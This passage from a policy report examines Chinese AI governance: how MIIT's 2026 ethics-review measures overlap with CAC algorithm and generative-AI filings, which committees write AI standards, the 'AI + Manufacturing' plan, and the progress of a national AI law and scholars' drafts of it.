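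The 2026 AI Ethics Measures don't add such a duty either, even in Geopolitechs' own full translation. Organisations register listed projects on the national ethics platform, which is separate from the CAC's registry. Article 26, which connects the two systems, removes a step.

The claim may be partly true. The statement on algorithm security describes the company's internal structure and management systems, so a provider may well have to show there that it has an ethics review system. That would not prove that a committee approved a particular project. A local CAC office could also ask for more than the published rules require.

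The CAC's checks touch on ethics. Its rules prohibit algorithms that encourage addiction, and the generative AI measures require steps against discrimination, which an ethics committee would also consider. But most of the process concerns security and content. Han Kun's lawyers describe detailed checks on account management and information screening, and the 2024 technical document deals with data and model safety. None of the listed filing papers covers whether a project has enough scientific or social value to justify its risks, which is the first question for an ethics committee.

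*算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a law article from Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the legal nature of algorithm filing and the scope of what companies must disclose remain unclear.

### Example: a chatbot for current affairs

A private company in Guangzhou wants to train its own model for a chatbot that discusses current affairs. Users will be able to publish their conversations in a public feed. The chatbot meets the registry's test. The company's ethics committee also decides that it belongs on the re-examination list because it could shape social attitudes on a large scale.

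| Step | Who decides | What it duplicates | Can it be waived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethics review, before development | The company's ethics committee | Algorithm design, data sources and bias, which the CAC process also covers | No |
| Expert re-examination | The Guangdong department in charge of AI ethics, through an expert panel | Influence on public opinion, which is also the CAC's concern | Possibly, under Article 26 |
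| Algorithm filing | The CAC or its Guangdong office | The description of the algorithm and its risks | No |
| Generative AI filing | The Guangdong CAC office, then the national CAC | Training data and discrimination | No |
| Security assessment | The company, which reports to the authorities | Emergency planning | No |
| Labelling | The company, with checks by app stores | Nothing in the ethics review | No |

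The company can reuse much of its ethics application in its CAC filings, especially the sections on data and risk, but it can't submit one approval in place of the other. The feed adds work because its ranking algorithm falls under a different registry category from the chatbot's model.

The main difficulty with the waiver is that the ethics review comes before development, while the CAC filing comes around launch, perhaps many months later. If Article 26 requires a completed filing, the waiver can't help a company with an entirely new product, and would mainly benefit those upgrading a service already in the registry. The company should ask the Guangdong department for a written answer before skipping re-examination. Without one, applying for re-examination is safer, since starting a listed project without it is a violation.

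A different design would change the procedure. If the chatbot used a model that another company had already filed, its developer could register the chatbot instead of making a generative AI filing. If only the company's employees used it, the generative AI measures would not apply, but the ethics review might. If the company later gave the chatbot a personality designed to offer lonely users companionship, it would need the new security assessment for human-like services, and the ethics committee would have to consider whether the risks had changed.

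## Preparing for what comes next: standards, industrial policy and the AI law

The rules on ethics review and filing leave much of the technical detail to standards, which several committees are still writing. The State Council also plans a national AI law, which could change who enforces those rules. A developer planning a project for 2027 or 2028 should track the standards and the law, along with industrial policy, which affects where funding and customers come from.

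### How a voluntary standard becomes a requirement

China has mandatory national standards, marked GB, and voluntary ones, marked GB/T. Most AI standards are voluntary. No agency can fine a company simply for ignoring a voluntary standard, though in practice companies may have little choice but to follow it.

The February 2024 document on testing generative AI is non-binding, but a company that designed its own tests would presumably have to convince the CAC that they were as good as the document's.

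Buyers can have the same effect without a regulator. If a state-owned steel company makes a standard a condition of a tender, suppliers must meet it to win the contract. Testing bodies can then check products against the standard, and customers come to expect products to pass. 环球网 reported that the national information technology standards committee (TC28) was already promoting such tests for speech, translation and digital assistant products when it launched its AI subcommittee in 2020.

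In 环球网's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读* (2024), Dong Jian, a main author of the government's 2024 guidelines on AI standards, says that standards help set the threshold for entering a market and that safety standards draw technical red lines.

### The 2020 and 2024 guidelines

The guidelines are plans that list the standards the government wants but contain few technical requirements. MOST signed the 2020 guidelines, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021), but not their 2024 successor, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025).

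| | 2020 guidelines | 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| First signatory | Standardization Administration of China, part of the market regulator | MIIT |
| Other signatories | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT | CAC, NDRC, Standardization Administration |
| Structure | Eight parts | Seven parts |
| Targets | Preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial system of standards by 2023 | By 2026, more than 50 new national and industry standards, over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and a part in at least 20 international standards |
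| Place of ethics | In "security and ethics" | In "safety and governance" |

The 2020 guidelines cover subjects ranging from terminology and chips to courts and farming. The part on security and ethics applies to all the others and is meant to create "a compliance system for AI". Most of its detail concerns security, which has six branches, including data and algorithms, supply chains and testing. A short paragraph on ethics lists healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for research.

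The 2024 guidelines are more specific about ethics and call for standards on ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics review. MIIT was therefore leading a plan for ethics review standards almost two years before it led the 2026 AI Ethics Measures.

Several details help explain why MOST did not sign in 2024. The 2020 guidelines took their industry list from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which MOST was then implementing. The 2024 guidelines refer instead to the AI+ programme and to "new-style industrialization", which is closer to MIIT's work. MIIT's science and technology department alone wrote the January 2024 draft, available in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The final version added a part on manufacturing. By then, the 2023 reorganisation had moved planning for high-tech industry from MOST to MIIT.

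SESEC describes the 2024 guidelines as an overhaul of the 2020 version, so having signed the earlier version gives MOST little claim to a role now. The ministry may still influence individual standards through the researchers it funds, but it no longer has a visible part in planning them.

### Who writes the standards

Three bodies matter most to AI developers:

- **MIIT's AI Standardization Technical Committee** belongs to the ministry, which issues standards for its own industries.
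- **TC28's AI subcommittee** works on general national standards, such as terminology and the technical framework for knowledge graphs. TC28 operates under the guidance of the market regulator and MIIT.
- **TC260**, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC. It wrote the February 2024 document on generative AI and has a special working group on the security of emerging technologies.

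TC28 and TC260 are both formally committees of the Standardization Administration, but MIIT has a role in TC28, while TC260 is closer to the CAC.

TC260 is the main author of standards on the security of generative AI services. MIIT is developing its own security standards for AI in industry and telecommunications, including ways to grade systems by risk, evaluate them and respond to emergencies.

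No single body is responsible for writing ethics standards. MIIT's committee and TC28's subcommittee seem most likely to write those for ethics review, since MIIT leads both the 2024 guidelines and the 2026 AI Ethics Measures, and its pilot programme for ethics review was also meant to produce standards. But the boundary between ethics and security standards is unclear. For example, the 2024 guidelines list robustness and traceability under governance, although both also matter for safety.

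A company with a public chatbot should therefore start with TC260's documents, while a company that sells AI to factories should start with MIIT's. An ethics committee should follow the governance standards, which may eventually set the limits on bias and risk that the 2026 measures lack.

### Industrial policy: the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions

In January 2026, MIIT and seven other agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing. The other agencies were the CAC, the NDRC, the ministries of education and commerce, the market regulator, the National Data Administration and the body that oversees centrally owned state companies. MOST was not among them. CSET translated the plan as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026).

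The agencies want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models by 2027. Other targets include 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses for other companies to copy. Local governments may offer vouchers for computing power and models, and a national investment fund is to support promising projects.

MOST's absence is more striking here than in the 2024 guidelines because the plan includes research. It calls for new key laboratories to explore brain-inspired intelligence and world models (AI systems that learn how an environment behaves), and for breakthroughs in advanced training chips. MOST may fund some of this work through its national projects, but the plan doesn't give it a formal role.

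The opinions contain no penalties, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law, though they could still affect what it has to do. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that predicts equipment failures in steel plants. The agent is not available to the public, so the CAC's rules on generative AI don't apply. But the plan encourages centrally owned companies to try out AI and provide large-scale opportunities to use it, and the body that oversees them signed the plan. If those companies require suppliers to meet MIIT's standards, the agent's seller will have to do so to sell to them.

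Under the plan, the agencies also want to classify and grade AI agents, and to explore ways of registering them, verifying their identity and controlling their access to systems. They plan to issue guidelines for reporting AI security risks. A developer of industrial agents could eventually face an MIIT registration system as well as, or instead of, the CAC's algorithm registry.

Under the plan, dated 25 December 2025, agencies are to put MIIT's measures on AI ethics into practice. Those measures were still a draft at the time, but the agencies behind the plan were already treating MIIT's version as the one that companies would follow.

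### The AI law since 2023

In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). In 2024, the State Council and the legislature both included the law in their annual plans.

In a reply dated 14 August 2024, MOST wrote that AI legislation was advancing in an orderly manner. It was responding to a proposal on the generative AI industry from the Chinese Peasants and Workers Democratic Party, one of the minor parties in China's political advisory body. MLex's *China's AI legislation is advancing in an orderly manner, ministry says* (2024) reports that the reply became public only around October.

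In 2025, the State Council's plan no longer named an AI bill and referred more generally to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. That October, the legislature made a smaller change, adding provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

Work on the AI law regained momentum in 2026. On 11 May, the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI, as well as laws covering data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious, listing AI among the projects in preparation, to be reviewed "as circumstances permit". *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (陈磊, 2026), a Legal Daily interview with two legal scholars, gives the wording of both plans.

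The NDRC has since spoken about the law twice. On 31 July, its spokesman Jiang Yi promised to speed up the legislative process, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). According to 覃建行's Caixin report, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-tech department, promised on 3 November to speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. She also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI.

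### Who is drafting it?

The government has not publicly named a drafter for the AI law. The State Council's 2023 plan does not appear to assign the bill to any department, and the legislature's 2026 plan leaves the research and drafting to unspecified "relevant parties".

Three ministries have commented on the law, but none has said who is drafting it. MOST's 2024 reply shows it knew about the project, but ministries routinely answer proposals on subjects within their remit. The justice minister, He Rong, said in March 2026 that work on AI legislation would speed up that year. Her ministry normally reviews the State Council's bills even when another department writes them. The NDRC's statements are the most recent and detailed, and they fit its reported job of coordinating AI policy, which could include announcing a law that another body is drafting.

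The change of spokesman suggests that MOST is no longer the main agency speaking publicly about the law, but it can't show how much MOST contributes in private, especially through its work for the Central Science and Technology Commission.

### What the scholars' drafts propose

Legal scholars have published several of their own drafts of an AI law. None is official, although some of the scholars advise the government. The drafts show which institutional choices the official drafters will have to make, including who should be in charge.

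The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, produced the earliest of the three main drafts. The draft, published in English by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), proposes a National AI Office to oversee the field. The office would probably take over much of the coordination now attributed to the NDRC. MOST could keep its role in funding research, which doesn't depend on an AI law, but its role in ethics supervision would depend on how much the new office took over.

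In April 2024, the drafters published version 2.0, which combines a negative list with a record-keeping system. Under a negative list, a company normally needs permission for the listed activities, while other activities face lighter requirements. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that government advisers on AI legislation helped write the draft. The agency that controlled the list would have more power over developers than MOST has now, because it could stop a product as well as set general rules for ethics committees.

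A second group, which included Zhang and Yang, circulated its draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) summarises the draft's system of supervision and penalties, which pays special attention to "critical AI". Some agency would have to decide which systems are critical, and whether that would be a new body or an existing ministry matters more to MOST than the category itself.

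Four law and legislation institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, published the newest draft in October 2026. 易天一 and 单玉晓 (2026) report in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on small firms. Its effect on the division of power between ministries is less clear. Reducing duplication would mainly affect the boundary between MIIT's ethics review and the CAC's filing system. MOST runs neither, but its general ethics rules would have to fit any simpler procedure.

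The CASS model law is the clearest of the three about a new central body, but that doesn't make a new body more likely. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (徐伟 and 张丽梅, 2024) lists unclear supervisory responsibility among five weaknesses in China's AI legislation. As a remedy, it proposes that central and local authorities work together and share governance with other parties.

### Sector rules first, or one law soon?

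Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, thinks China should continue with rules for particular areas and pass a unified law when conditions are right. In his interview with 陈磊, he argues that narrow rules have already dealt with problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. AI also differs so much between industries that a law covering everything could end up as a set of empty principles. Court cases and local legislation give national lawmakers evidence about what works.

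He would judge the timing by how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and the existing regulations. These conditions are sensible, but AI changes so quickly that someone could always argue that lawmakers don't yet understand it well enough.

Some evidence supports the gradual approach. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a progression from local experiments to national standards in autonomous driving and financial AI. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) similarly presents local AI legislation as preparation for national rules on AI safety. Existing laws already cover some AI companies. According to 检察日报, police announced or pursued a case in September 2025 against a supplier of training data that had processed facial data without the required privacy assessment, and the local force penalised it.

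王怡 (2026) argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that China needs a unified AI law because its scattered rules leave some problems unregulated while several agencies supervise others. She wants public trust to be the law's central purpose.

The low legal rank of the current rules is another problem. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by 检察日报, says a court can use the generative AI measures to judge whether a company took proper care, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone infringed it.

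According to an editors' note to 杨建军, 张凌寒, 周辉 and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, the mainstream academic view supports faster AI legislation, but scholars disagree considerably about the law's goals, structure and specific rules.

The strongest argument for a unified law is that it could reduce duplicated compliance. Ministries can try to coordinate through their own rules, but the scope of the Article 26 waiver was unclear. A law could settle such questions and bind every agency. It would be less useful for technical details, such as how to test a model, because these soon go out of date.

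The State Council's May plan and the NDRC's November statement both combine the two approaches, with a comprehensive law and separate legislation on subjects such as data and algorithms. Companies should therefore expect new sector rules even if the AI law is close to completion.

### What to look for in an official draft

The legislature normally reviews a bill three times and publishes drafts for comment, so companies should have some warning. These provisions would matter most:

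- **The lead department.** Does the law create a new office, choose an existing agency or leave each ministry in charge of its own field? If it names agencies by function, as the CAC's rules do, "science and technology department" would normally mean MOST.
- **Ethics review.** Does the law assign AI ethics to MIIT, MOST or both? A penalty for skipping a review would close one of the main gaps in the current system, and the agency able to impose it would gain considerable power.
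- **Duplicate procedures.** Can one approval replace another? The law should say which approvals count, whether a company must already have completed them and who decides in a dispute.
- **Filing and security assessments.** Zhi wants to move these from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. That could allow heavier penalties than the current fines.
- **References to standards.** If the law requires AI systems to meet "relevant national standards", documents that are now voluntary could become binding. TC260 and the committees linked to MIIT would then have much more influence.
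- **Research and testing.** Does the law apply during development or only after release? Zhi also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some protection if things go wrong. The agency that admits companies to a sandbox could become their first point of contact.
- **Responsibility for harm.** How does the law divide liability between the developer of a model, the company that offers it to the public and the user? A business that builds on someone else's model may need to change its contracts.
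- **Existing rules.** Does the law replace the current measures, or do they remain in force until each ministry revises them? During a transition, a company might have to meet the requirements of both the new law and the old rules.
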